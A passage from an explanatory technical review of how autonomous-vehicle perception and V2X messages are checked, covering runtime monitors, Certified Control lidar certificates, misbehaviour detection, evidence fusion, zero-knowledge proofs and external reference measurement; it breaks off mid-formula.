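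PerSyS raised a serious alarm when the modules disagreed about an object in the car's own lane. The researchers counted the alarm as correct if a collision was due within 20 seconds. The share of false alarms was zero in clear daylight, 0.6% at night, 5% in traffic and 8.5% in rain, where Apollo sometimes misclassified patches of wet road as obstacles. On average, the alarms came about four seconds before impact. The simulated car usually drove at 25 mph, so this left about 45 metres, ample room to stop.

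Antonante and colleagues conclude that PerSyS would have prevented nearly all the accidents, but their percentages may support only a narrower claim. A share of ten runs cannot be as small as 0.6%, and the correct and false shares add up to 100% in every condition. The percentages therefore appear to be shares of the alarms, so they would not show how many dangerous moments raised no alarm. The crash also suited the method, because the camera was the weak module and the other sensors could contradict it.

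Less serious alarms, for objects outside the car's lane, were far more often false. The false alarm rate ranged from 4% at night to 68% in traffic. These false alarms occurred mostly because Apollo's camera software misjudged objects on sidewalks and in other lanes. A car can log such alarms without braking, but an investigator who later read the log would have to know that most of them were unimportant.

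A second experiment fed the car false satellite positions for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. PerSyS detected the problem every time. It correctly named the faulty modules in 46% of cases with tests over two moments, but never with tests at a single moment. Three modules (the satellite receiver, the motion sensor and the position estimate) should be enough to locate one fault, but the false signal made two of them wrong because the position estimate used the satellite data.

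Locating the fault affects what the car can safely do next. If the monitor can identify the camera as faulty, the car can rely on its other sensors long enough to pull over. Aslam and colleagues point out that an immediate stop may not be safe at highway speed. In their design, a separate component selects the response to an alarm.

### Estimating reliability without a reference

An operator can also use disagreements between sensors to estimate how often each sensor is wrong. With a fleet, it can collect millions of disagreements without paying anyone to label the scenes. In 2019, Berk and colleagues proposed using Bayesian inference to find the error rates that best fit the observed pattern of agreement.

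A simplified case shows why it can work. Three sensors watch the same patch of road and report whether something is there. If errors are rare and independent, two sensors disagree about as often as one or the other is wrong, so their disagreement rate is roughly the sum of their error rates. Suppose the camera and lidar disagree in 3% of moments, the camera and radar in 6%, and the lidar and radar in 5%. Then:

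camera error ≈ (3% + 6% − 5%) / 2 = 2%

The same calculation gives 1% for the lidar and 4% for the radar. It would not work with only two sensors, because one disagreement rate is not enough to determine two unknown error rates. The same obstacle arises when diagnosing a single fault.

The calculation fails if the sensors make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose all three also miss an object together in another 1% of moments. They agree in those moments, so the disagreement rates stay at 3%, 6% and 5%, and the estimates stay at 2%, 1% and 4%. But the true error rates rise to 3%, 2% and 5%, so the lidar's true error rate is twice its estimate. More data from the same sensors would make the estimates look more precise without correcting them.

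*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) tested Berk and colleagues' method on real data from an area where the views of five sensors overlapped. The researchers compared the method's estimates with error rates calculated from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The two did not match exactly but were of the same order of magnitude. That is accurate enough to detect when one car's radar has become much worse than the rest of the fleet's, but not for a safety case, where a factor of three in the error rate could decide whether the vehicle is acceptable.

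### The cost of shared misses

Suppose two channels each miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous objects, and the car brakes when either detects something. If the misses were independent, the car would fail to brake for 1 in a million dangerous objects. If 5% of each channel's misses had a shared cause, such as heavy spray, the car would fail to brake for about 1 in 20,000 (0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵).

Engineers would therefore gain more from reducing the misses the two channels share than from reducing their separate ones. Halving the shared misses would lower the joint rate to about 1 in 40,000, while halving the separate misses of both channels would leave it at about 1 in 20,000. A third sensor would barely lower the rate if the same spray blinded it too.

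The rule for combining the channels also matters. A car that brakes when either channel detects an object also brakes for the false detections of both. Requiring both channels to agree prevents most of this false braking, but then the car misses an object whenever either channel does, about 1 time in 500, which is worse than one channel alone. With three channels and a majority rule, a false detection in one channel doesn't make the car brake. The car then misses about 3 objects in a million if the channels' misses are independent, and more if the channels tend to miss the same objects.

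The 5% in this example is an assumption, and a real figure is hard to obtain. Testers can't get it from the vehicle's own channels alone, because in a joint miss the channels don't disagree and the log shows no alarm. They have to compare both channels with an outside reference. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 20,000, they would need about 60,000 representative dangerous objects with no joint misses. For 1 in a million, they would need about three million.

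### Certified Control

A monitor is itself software and may contain errors. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Toyota Research Institute set out to make one small enough to prove correct. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when there is danger, and prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They think a monitor that interprets the sensor data for itself is unlikely to meet all three requirements.

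Their example is a simple lidar monitor in snow. Lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes, so the monitor needs a threshold for how many nearby reflections count as an obstacle. If it brakes only when at least 10% of the points are close, it may miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. A much lower threshold would make the car brake for snow. A program that tells snowflakes from motorcycles would solve the problem but be too complicated to verify.

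In Certified Control, the complex main controller has to find evidence that the road is clear. It selects lidar points and submits them with the proposed action as a certificate. The monitor only checks the certificate, and blocks or replaces the action if the check fails. The design relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

A lidar point is good evidence that nothing solid stood between the sensor and the point of reflection, because light travelled from one to the other and back. The sensor signs each point cryptographically, so the controller can leave points out but can't invent or alter them. Leaving them out doesn't help the controller pass, because the monitor requires points across the whole path.

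In the version that Guajardo and colleagues describe, the controller also groups the points into objects and gives each group a velocity. The monitor then makes five checks:

- Contiguity: neighbouring points in an object lie within a maximum distance of each other, so the controller can't merge a pedestrian with a car some way off.
- Velocity: the points in an object all move at about the velocity that the certificate states for it.
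- Density: the monitor divides the view ahead into a grid, and every cell contains at least one point. Open sky counts as a point at infinite distance.
- Ground height: every point that the controller labels as road is at road level.
- Stopping distance: no object is closer than the distance the car needs to avoid it, given both their speeds.

Guajardo and colleagues tested this in a simulator, with one scenario based on the Tempe crash. The controller grouped the points correctly, but the monitor would have ordered emergency braking because the bicycle crossing the road was within the stopping distance. The checks use an object's class only to separate the ground from everything else, so the changes of class that disrupted Uber's tracking would not have affected them. A real road would be harder than the simulation, though, because the checks make no allowance for sensor noise or missing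 points.

### A proof and a model car

Jackson and colleagues proved a simpler certificate correct. It contains only rows of lidar points that span the lane ahead, with no objects or velocities. Every point must lie beyond the stopping distance, and the gap between neighbouring points in a row must not exceed a limit δ. The first and last points in each row must be within δ of the lane's edges.

The proof is geometric. Suppose an obstacle wider than δ stands within the stopping distance. It is too wide to fit in any gap, so it must block the line from the sensor to at least one point in the certificate. But that point lies beyond the stopping distance, and light could not have reached it through the obstacle, so no such obstacle exists. A similar argument using the spacing between rows covers the obstacle's height.

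Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers what a faulty or malicious controller could submit. If it includes any points on a nearby obstacle, the distance check fails. If it leaves them all out, the resulting gap makes the density check fail. If it submits only points from the clear part of the lane, they don't reach both edges. If it invents points, their signatures are invalid.

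The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, almost 70 times as many. Most of the controller's lines belong to general-purpose libraries, and only 98 are specific to building the certificate. A production car would use large neural networks instead of this basic snow filter, so the gap would be much wider. The monitor in an earlier paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, also called *Certified Control*, had 82 lines. The team shortened it partly by making the controller sort the points before submitting them.

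The physical tests used a remote-controlled car at one-tenth scale. The researchers dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti when the road behind was clear. When they made the snow filter so aggressive that it also removed plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificates because of the gaps. *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception* (Wang, 2020) describes the tests as successful "in simple scenarios". The car did not sign its lidar points, so the protection against invented data has been designed and its timing measured, but it has not been tested on the road.

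### False alarms and blind spots

A certificate can fail even when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the controller may stop it from producing good evidence for a safe action, and the monitor will then intervene. They consider this reasonable for software that has failed, but less so where the intervention is itself risky, such as hard braking in dense traffic. Guajardo and colleagues found that a check may also fail when a surface lies at a steep angle to the lidar, because consecutive points on it can be far apart even though the object is whole.

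Cameras caused more problems. Chow and colleagues built a certificate for lane lines, and the monitor checks that the lines are plausibly spaced and match bright edges in the image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several real errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lane lines when cars queuing at a light hid them or when the paint had faded. These examples don't include a rate per mile, so they don't show how often a car with such a monitor would brake unnecessarily.

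The lidar certificate can also pass when there is an obstacle ahead, because the gaps between lidar beams widen with distance. One setting that Chow and colleagues tried rules out objects wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, which they give as the stopping distance from 70 mph, it rules out only objects wider than 90 centimetres. That is enough to rule out a car, but not a motorcycle or a pedestrian. A tighter setting needs more points and more checking time.

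The proof covers only obstacles that exceed the limits in both width and height. A pole may be too thin, and the arm of a parking barrier may fall between two rows of the scan. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so the vehicle stops for both. The version with objects doesn't detect whether the controller has split one object into several.

All of this depends on the sensor being right. A signature shows that a reading came from the lidar unaltered, but a lidar that is misaligned or receiving an attacker's false light pulses will sign its wrong readings too. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the monitor could have its own sensor, with the certificate indicating where to look. This would catch some faults in the first sensor, although both could still miss the same things in heavy spray.

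Stored certificates might also be useful after a crash, because an investigator could rerun a 32-line check far more easily than a neural network. The choice of signature scheme would then matter, because the fastest one that Jackson and colleagues timed would not protect the record against the manufacturer. It signs and verifies 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds using a secret that the sensor and the monitor share, and anyone who holds that secret can forge signatures. Ed25519, a public-key scheme, took 18.1 milliseconds for the same 100 points, but it lets outsiders verify signatures without being able to forge them. The investigator would still need assurance that the manufacturer had kept no copy of the sensor's private key.

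## Messages and signals to other road users

V2X messages carry a vehicle's reports about itself to receivers that, unlike a monitor inside the vehicle, cannot draw on its sensors to check them. When a car approaches a junction from behind a building, its message is most useful to a receiver that cannot see the car, but that receiver is also the least able to check the message.

### Positions and object lists

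Vehicles broadcast two main kinds of report: messages about themselves, and warnings about events such as emergency braking or a traffic jam. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) describes the European version of the first kind, the cooperative awareness message, and its American counterpart, the basic safety message. Both give the sender's position, heading, speed, steering-wheel angle and size. They typically reach vehicles 100 to 500 metres away, depending on the buildings nearby.

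The other kind of message, called the collective perception message in Europe, lists the objects that the sender's sensors have detected. It gives each object's position relative to the sender, and the receiver converts that into a map position using the sender's stated location. If the stated location is off by three metres, the map position of every listed object will be off by three metres too.

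An object's absence from the list a vehicle sends is harder to interpret. According to *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (2026), vehicles following the SAE standard send every object they detect, while those following the European standard send a subset chosen by rules about how the objects move. A pedestrian missing from a list sent under the European standard may therefore still be in plain view of the sender.

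### What a signature proves

The sender's computer signs each message with a private key. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, which comes with a certificate from an authority. If anyone alters the message on the way, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the message came unaltered from the holder of a certified key.

A valid signature on a message doesn't show that the content is true. Van der Heijden, Al-Momani and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Position Verification for VANETs using Subjective Logic*, call this one of the main remaining challenges for vehicle networks. Signatures keep out people without keys, but every car on the network has a key. A car with a faulty satellite receiver, or one whose owner has tampered with it, still signs its wrong position, just as a misaligned lidar signs its wrong readings.

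Privacy rules also limit what a signature reveals about the sender. If each car kept one certificate for life, anyone with a few radio receivers could follow it around a city. Cars therefore switch between temporary identities called pseudonyms. A receiver can verify that a certified vehicle sent a message, but it can't easily check whether that vehicle has sent false messages before.

Misbehaviour detection fills part of this gap by checking whether a message's content matches the real world, even though its signature is valid.

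### Four checks on a stated position

The simplest check is whether a message is physically plausible, as with a car's own sensors. Radio range adds another limit, because a receiver can't pick up messages from far beyond it. If a message claims to come from 900 metres away, the claimed position is probably false. The limit is imprecise because obstacles affect radio range. In simulated Luxembourg traffic, van der Heijden and colleagues found that the 250-metre limit used in earlier work caused too many errors. They chose 400 metres instead, accepting some missed detections in return for fewer false alarms. They set that limit using an attacker who added 300 metres in each of two directions, a displacement of 424 metres, but a smaller displacement can be enough to make a car brake.

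A Kalman filter checks whether a message fits the ones before it. For each neighbouring vehicle, the receiver keeps an estimate of position and speed, along with how uncertain the estimate is. Between messages it moves the estimate forward. When a new message arrives, it takes the difference r between the stated and predicted positions and compares it with the expected spread of such differences, described by a covariance matrix S:

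d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

If the sender is honest and the errors follow a normal distribution, d² for a position on a flat map follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.21 only 1% of the time. A receiver can therefore use 9.21 as the limit and fail any message above it. Suppose the expected error is one metre in each direction. If the stated position is two metres ahead of the prediction and one metre to the side, d² = 2² + 1² = 5 and the message passes. If it is four metres ahead and one to the side, d² = 4² + 1² = 17 and the message fails. An honest car sending ten messages a second would still have one fail about every ten seconds, so a receiver should probably wait for several failures before treating the sender as untrustworthy.

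The filter also helps a receiver recognize a vehicle that has changed its pseudonym. In *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations*, Tsukada, Arii and colleagues (2021) compare a message from an unknown sender with the filter's prediction for every vehicle the receiver is already tracking. If one prediction is close enough, the receiver concludes that the message came from that vehicle under a new pseudonym.

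A vehicle that always reports itself ten metres ahead of its true position will pass a check for smooth movement. Tsukada and colleagues exclude such constant offsets from their study for this reason. The receiver's own sensors can detect an offset if they have a clear view and the offset is larger than their error. Detecting no car where a message places one is good evidence against the message, but it is no evidence if a truck blocks the view.

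Object lists from third parties can tell the receiver about vehicles it doesn't yet know of. In Tsukada and colleagues' design, the receiver first applies the same position checks to the sender of a list. It then ignores any listed object that is farther from the sender than a sensor could reach, so an attacker can only invent objects within that range. If a remaining object matches no vehicle the receiver knows, the receiver starts a new track for it, which it can compare with that vehicle's own message when one arrives.

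*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) lists some of the false messages in VeReMi, a standard public dataset for testing such checks. They include random positions, one fixed position sent repeatedly, positions with a constant offset, random speeds, and correct values sent late. A Kalman filter should catch the random values easily. Late messages are more like constant offsets, because a message one second old puts a car travelling at 45 mph about 20 metres behind its real position but still on a smooth track.

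### How often the checks work

Tsukada and colleagues tested their checks on two simulated versions of Luxembourg's traffic. One vehicle in ten was an attacker, and attackers shifted the position in 30% of their messages by about 3 metres to a few tens of metres. The table gives the average percentages of false messages and of valid messages that receivers rejected.

| Evidence available to the receiver | False, with motorway | Valid, with motorway | False, ordinary roads | Valid, ordinary roads |
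|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front sensor | 86.0 | 24.0 | 91.2 | 45.0 |
| All-round sensor | 85.8 | 22.8 | 91.1 | 43.6 |
| Front sensor and others' lists | 87.0 | 18.2 | 90.4 | 31.0 |
| All-round sensor and others' lists | 88.3 | 16.1 | 89.9 | 29.6 |

Other vehicles' lists helped much more than a better sensor did, which supports using evidence from a different position. The lists reduced the number of valid messages that were rejected, but hardly changed the number of false messages that were accepted.

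The false alarm rate is still very high. If about 3% of all messages were false, the best setup on the motorway network would reject about 26 false messages and 156 valid ones out of every 1,000, so six out of every seven rejected messages would be valid. Receivers started each run with no tracks and rejected almost everything at first, which may inflate the averages, but even at the best moment that setup rejected 12.9% of valid messages.

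Many of these rejections occur because the method rejects all messages from a vehicle that has just appeared nearby if the receiver's sensors haven't detected it and it isn't on anyone's list, even if the messages are true. This is more worrying than the number of rejections because a car coming out from behind a building can meet these conditions, and V2X is supposed to help in that situation.

Rejecting messages also affects safety. Van der Heijden and colleagues detected suspicious messages in their simulation but did not discard them, and they warned that filtering would bring a significant safety risk in real use.

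### Weighing contradictory witnesses

When checks or vehicles disagree, the receiver needs a rule for combining them. Many researchers use subjective logic, which records an opinion about a statement as three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability of the statement before any evidence. The receiver can convert the opinion into a single probability, b + u × a.

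The numbers have a natural reading as counts of evidence. In the version used by *PaTAS* (2025), with r observations for the statement, s against it and a constant W, the opinion is:

(b, d, u) = (r, s, W) / (W + r + s)

With W = 2, seven observations for and one against give (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).

Suppose one vehicle holds that opinion about the statement "there is a car in the junction", and another holds (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The usual rule for combining independent witnesses is cumulative fusion. Its divisor is k = 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the results are:

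- belief = (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.36 ≈ 0.44
- disbelief = (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2) / 0.36 ≈ 0.44
- uncertainty = (0.2 × 0.2) / 0.36 ≈ 0.11

The two witnesses contradict each other, yet the stated uncertainty, u, has fallen from 0.2 to 0.11. This is because u depends only on the amount of evidence in this system, and together there are now eight observations for and eight against, more than either witness had alone. Two witnesses who agreed on (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) would also end up with an uncertainty of 0.11.

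That makes sense for a coin, where eight heads and eight tails are decent evidence that it is fair, but much less sense for a junction, which either has a car in it or doesn't. If two sources disagree about the car, one of them is wrong. A planner that uses only u will miss that warning, so it should check for conflict separately. Adding more sources doesn't solve this, because, as *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) explains, uncertainty tends towards zero as cumulative fusion adds opinions.

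A receiver that doubts a witness can discount its opinion before fusing it with others. In the formula given by *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026), the receiver multiplies the witness's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the witness, and moves the rest into uncertainty. If the receiver's opinion of the second vehicle's reliability is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), that vehicle's opinion changes from (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) to (0.05, 0.35, 0.6). Fusing this with the first vehicle's opinion gives about (0.63, 0.19, 0.18), which is closer to the opinion of the more trusted witness. *Multi-View Trust Evaluation for Collaborator Selection via Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) uses opinions in a similar way, fusing several vehicles' views of a potential collaborator into one trust score. Such scores need a history of the vehicle, though, and each change of pseudonym cuts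 that history short.

The result also depends on how a check is converted into an opinion. Van der Heijden and colleagues convert the radio-range check so that uncertainty is highest at the 400-metre limit and falls on both sides, which gives any position well inside the limit a belief close to 1. A passed plausibility check like this should instead leave the uncertainty high, because being within radio range is very weak evidence that a position is true. An invented car 50 metres ahead also passes. With a spread of 100 metres, that car would get a belief of 0.998, and if the neighbouring vehicles then contributed an opinion of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) against it, the fused belief would still be 0.99. Such high belief probably contributes to the low detection rates that they report for small changes in position.

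### Invented and hidden objects

Shared object lists create two further risks. If a list is false, the receiver may brake for an object that doesn't exist, or drive on because the list leaves out a real one.

Ghost objects also appear without any attacker. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) simulated vehicles that combine received lists with their own detections. Satellite positioning errors alone created ghost vehicles, four on average in one setting. About 3.4 vehicles reported each object, so most objects had several slightly different reported positions. When two reported positions for one car are far enough apart, the software counts two cars.

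*Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) counts a detection as a ghost if it matches no real object or lies more than five metres from the one it matches. The rate of ghosts rose with the share of vehicles sending lists of detected objects, even when sensor noise was low. All of the ghosts lay within the receiver's own sensing range, which is consistent with the receiver failing to match a received object with one it had already detected. So an extra car on a list isn't enough to show that somebody is lying.

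Several defences compare the lists with one another. *Zero-Knowledge Proof of Traffic* (Tao, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2023) cites results for MISO-V, which looks for contradictions where vehicles' views overlap. In a simulated T-junction, MISO-V verified 80% of the data, with 20% false positives. Another method in the same comparison builds up trust in each sender. It took 12.5 seconds to decide, during which a car at 45 mph travels 250 metres.

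*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) checks collaborators against the receiver's own perception. The receiver tries out subsets of its collaborators, measures how far each combined result differs from what it perceives alone, and keeps those that are consistent with it. It doesn't need to know in advance how many collaborators are malicious. But an honest report of a cyclist hidden from the receiver also differs from the receiver's view. If the tolerance is too tight, the method rejects the information that made sharing worthwhile.

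*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) judges each combination of vehicle and object separately, so that one lie can count against a vehicle whose other reports are true. It treats an object's omission from a report as evidence of absence only if the sender declares that it can see that location. This solves much of the problem of omitted objects, because the receiver can assess an object that the attacker never mentions, provided that other vehicles report on it. The method assumes a single attacker.

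The same lists could also be used to check the vehicle that receives them. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, by Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, proposes combining data from every connected vehicle and roadside sensor covering a road into a common picture, then comparing each vehicle's own list with it. If one vehicle's list lacked a pedestrian that all the others included, this would suggest a perception failure in that vehicle, which could then hand control to a fallback system. The monitor could run at the roadside, separate from the car it checks, but it would have only the data the car transmitted and might be too slow to help.

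### Collusion and empty views

Every method that counts witnesses assumes that they are independent. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) states this condition for cumulative fusion, and colluding vehicles violate it. For example, an honest vehicle might see an empty junction and assign belief, disbelief and uncertainty of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) to the claim that a car is there, while two colluding vehicles both report (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The fused opinion is about (0.58, 0.35, 0.08), which favours the false report and has lower uncertainty than any of the three original opinions. One attacker can get the same effect by using several pseudonyms at once, if the system allows it.

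The formula can fail even when the witnesses are honest. It would count three robotaxis from one fleet as three independent observers, even though they probably run the same software and so could make the same mistake. A receiver could cap the weight of any one fleet, but only if the messages revealed each sender's fleet, and pseudonyms exist partly to hide such information.

In van der Heijden and colleagues' neighbour check, a receiver without neighbours has no other evidence to fuse, so it is completely uncertain about a new position. That uncertainty is correct, but the receiver must still decide whether to accept the message. Rejecting it could mean ignoring a real warning, while accepting it lets anyone with a certified radio stop traffic.

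The sensible response to an unconfirmed message probably depends on whether it would make the car more or less cautious. An unconfirmed report of a hidden car can justify easing off the accelerator, since a false report then delays the car by only a few seconds, but it shouldn't trigger hard braking in dense traffic. An unconfirmed report that the road is clear shouldn't make the car go faster than it would without the message. At some junctions, roadside sensors could cover the area the car can't see, within the limits of their accuracy.

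### Two cryptographic proposals

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Two proposals use these proofs in V2X, but to prove quite different things.

In *Hermes' Seal* (2026), Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, most of them at the US standards institute NIST, propose that vehicles prove their reports satisfy a regulator's rules. The regulator turns the rules into a fixed set of equations, called a circuit. It gives manufacturers a key for making proofs and publishes another for checking them. The vehicle feeds private data, such as its speed, position and detection confidence, into the circuit and sends out a signed proof of about 128 bytes.

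In their main example, a car approaching a stop sign proves that it still has room to stop. With speed v, reaction time t, friction coefficient μ and gravity g, the distance it needs is:

d = vt + v² / (2μg)

At 30 mph (13.41 m/s), with a one-second reaction and μ = 0.75, the stopping distance is 13.41 + 12.22 ≈ 25.6 metres. Preparing the data and making the proof took 8 milliseconds with a graphics processor and 18 without, and checking the proof took 1 millisecond with it and 3 without. That is fast enough for a moving car, although the team measured these times on a high-end PC processor and graphics card.

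A second example tests a perception system on five of a regulator's images, which contain 20 objects in total, without revealing what the system detected. The system found 15 of the objects but missed one of the five marked as safety-critical, so it failed the test. The proof took 87 milliseconds with the graphics processor and 222 without it.

These times are short because the circuit checks only the outputs of perception. Proving that a neural network itself ran correctly takes far longer. Hasan and colleagues cite 20 to 30 seconds for one well-known image classifier, and up to eight hours for another method.

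The method gains that speed by not checking whether the inputs match what is on the road. Hasan and colleagues assume that the sensors are sound, and they acknowledge that a malicious perception system could supply favourable inputs and still obtain a valid proof. They suggest running the model in protected hardware in future, which could show that the approved software processed real sensor data, but not that it had recognized everything in front of the car.

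The protocol has a receiver treat any report with a valid proof as "validated truth", but a car that fails to recognize a stop sign can produce a valid proof that it is safe. This is because the published circuit returns "safe" if the sign is far enough away or if the detection confidence is below the threshold. The written rule that the circuit is supposed to implement would return "unsafe" when the confidence is that low, so this may be a mistake, but either version would produce valid proofs. The circuit also takes the two distances it compares as inputs and doesn't calculate either from the car's speed or position.

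Hermes' Seal may be more useful to investigators than to other cars. Each proof includes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the vehicle's private data. The vehicle can't later match that code to different data. After a crash, the regulator can demand the original values and check them against the code, which would expose a company that had edited its speed or confidence figures afterwards. The system also depends on the regulator to destroy the secret numbers used to create the keys, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

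Tao and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo, instead try to prove that a reported vehicle exists. Their method relies on the fact that normally only a nearby observer can connect the pseudonym a car broadcasts with its number plate. An observing vehicle derives a private key from the two and signs a message with it. A second observer of the same car independently derives the same key. Anyone who receives both signatures can tell that the same key made them, and so that both senders knew the same pairing, without learning the plate number.

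In a simulated day of Luxembourg traffic, receivers confirmed between 80% and 96% of reported vehicles in this way, with the best results in dense traffic. About 65% of confirmations came within one second and 80% within two. Repeating each proof every three seconds raised the data each vehicle sent by about 25%, from 6 to 7.5 kilobits per second. Tao and colleagues don't report computing time. Each proof is one ordinary digital signature, which takes little computation, but they also recommend making the key slow to calculate so that outsiders can't find it by guessing plates.

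The reported false-positive rate of zero makes the method look better than it is. Receivers withhold unconfirmed vehicles from the planner, so the 4% to 20% of real vehicles that no second witness confirms are treated much the same as vehicles whose messages were wrongly rejected. The simulation also assumed that every vehicle was connected, had a front camera and could read the plates around it.

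Two matching signatures prove only a narrow claim, because the signed message contains the observer's pseudonym but not the position of the observed car. A vehicle that has seen a car could therefore attach a valid proof to a false position for it, and once a car is confirmed, the receiver immediately accepts later data about it. Two colluding vehicles can also agree on an invented plate and pseudonym. Tao and colleagues propose discouraging this by giving less credit to pairs that confirm each other often, so that a fifth match within 15 minutes might count for a fifth as much. They also state that no such proof can show that a road is empty.

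The method can only confirm road users who have both a number plate and some kind of radio identity. The woman killed by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe had neither. Hermes' Seal could in principle cover pedestrians, but its proof would only have shown that Uber's software followed its rules when it classified her as a bicycle, not that the classification was correct.

### Lights and displays for pedestrians

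A pedestrian at the kerb can't check a signature or compare object lists. People can look for a nod or a wave from a human driver. For driverless cars, designers have proposed external displays instead, such as a light strip or a walking figure that means the car is giving way. Other lights indicate the vehicle's state, such as a turquoise lamp that shows automated driving is on.

These signals are self-reports, and the same software that plans the car's path usually controls them. If the world model has lost track of a pedestrian, the display cannot correct for this. When the car has detected an adult on the left but not a child on the right, both see the same "giving way" signal, but it may be false for the child.

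Experiments suggest that pedestrians quickly come to rely on displays that signal what an automated car will do. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz tested 18 people in virtual reality in 2019 and showed some of them displays that gave wrong information. Participants trusted the car from the start. The errors reduced their trust sharply, but it soon recovered. In 2020, Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people make 50 crossings each in a simulator. The display normally lit up only when the car gave way. In two crossings it lit up but the car kept going, and some participants walked into the road.

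A simulated car cannot hurt anyone, so people may take more risks in these experiments than they would on a street. But the training effect could be stronger outside the laboratory, because someone who lives on a robotaxi route might see a display work hundreds of times before it fails.

Pedestrians can check the display against one other piece of evidence, the car's movement. This evidence comes from the same vehicle, but a car that is visibly slowing has already begun to do what the display indicates. A display that lights up before the car brakes gives pedestrians more notice, but there is no braking yet to check it against. If it lights up a second after braking begins, it saves less time, but pedestrians who look at the car can see whether it is slowing.

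## Measuring a vehicle from outside

Engineers measure a vehicle from outside using lidar on lampposts, cameras on drones and satellite receivers on test vehicles. They then compare the recorded positions and speeds with those the vehicle reports. The outside record can be accurate to a few centimetres on a test track, but it is usually much less accurate on an ordinary street.

### Receivers, lampposts and drones

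The most accurate references are satellite receivers with real-time kinematic (RTK) correction. A base station at a known position measures the errors in the satellite signals and sends them to the receiver. In *Reference Systems for Environmental Perception*, Brahmi, Siedersberger and colleagues combined such a receiver with motion sensors to measure position 100 times a second, accurate to 2 cm. If the car under test and a target vehicle each carry one of these systems, the difference between their positions gives the distance that the car's sensors should have measured.

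To check the 2 cm figure, the team compared the parked car's position with that from a more accurate receiver. They also built a stereo camera system that locates markers on its roof as the car drives through a light barrier. As a rule, they want a reference to be ten times as accurate as the system under test, though they accept a smaller margin if the reference is reliable and nothing better exists.

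Only road users who carry a receiver appear in this kind of record. A pedestrian can wear one in a backpack, but *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that the backpack changes how the pedestrian looks to other sensors. Testers can also fit the car with better sensors than its own. That works for driver-assistance systems, but automated vehicles often already carry the best sensors available.

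Roadside sensors and drones record everyone in view. A drone films from above, so cars rarely block its view of one another. *The highD Dataset* (2018), a collection of drone recordings from German highways, says that road users should ideally not know about the measurement. Road users will eventually learn about a permanent roadside sensor, and an operator who knows its location could tune its cars to drive well there.

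### Lining up the two records

To put the vehicle's object list on the same map as the outside record, testers need the vehicle's position and heading. A heading error of one degree shifts an object that is 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres to the side. The position should come from the outside record, because an error in the vehicle's reported position would shift every object on its list, as it does with V2X lists. Testers also have to choose which point on a car to compare, because a satellite receiver gives the position of its antenna and a detector gives the centre of a bounding box.

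The clocks also have to agree. In *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded by two cooperating vehicles, all the sensors stayed within about 1 millisecond of each other. The paper reports that offsets in existing datasets typically exceed 20 milliseconds, enough to misplace an object by 40 cm at 72 km/h. Setting the clocks once isn't enough, because the offset can drift. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) distinguishes a clock's offset from its skew, the difference in rate that causes this drift. A clock that gains 10 microseconds every second is 36 milliseconds fast after an hour, which produces a position error of about half a metre at 15 m/s.

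Delay inside a system is harder to measure when testers can't open it, because a car that appears half a metre behind its true position may be misplaced or reported late. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with three commercial roadside systems in *Evaluating Roadside Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*. They drove the same straight line in both directions at constant speed. Suppose a system reports everything 100 milliseconds late and half a metre too far east. At 10 m/s, a car heading east will seem 50 milliseconds late, and a car heading west will seem 150 milliseconds late. The average, 100 milliseconds, is the true delay. After the testers correct for it, the remaining half metre is the position error.

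The testers can then match the vehicle's detections with real road users. Zhang and colleagues choose the pairing with the smallest total distance, and accept a pair only if its two positions are within 1.5 metres of each other, a limit from an SAE standard for vehicle-to-vehicle messages. They count an unmatched road user as missed and an unmatched detection as false, so a car reported 1.6 metres from its true position produces both errors.

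Brahmi and colleagues match on more than position. For a reference object i and a detected object j, they calculate

a_ij = √(w₁ε₁² + w₂ε₂² + … + wₙεₙ²)

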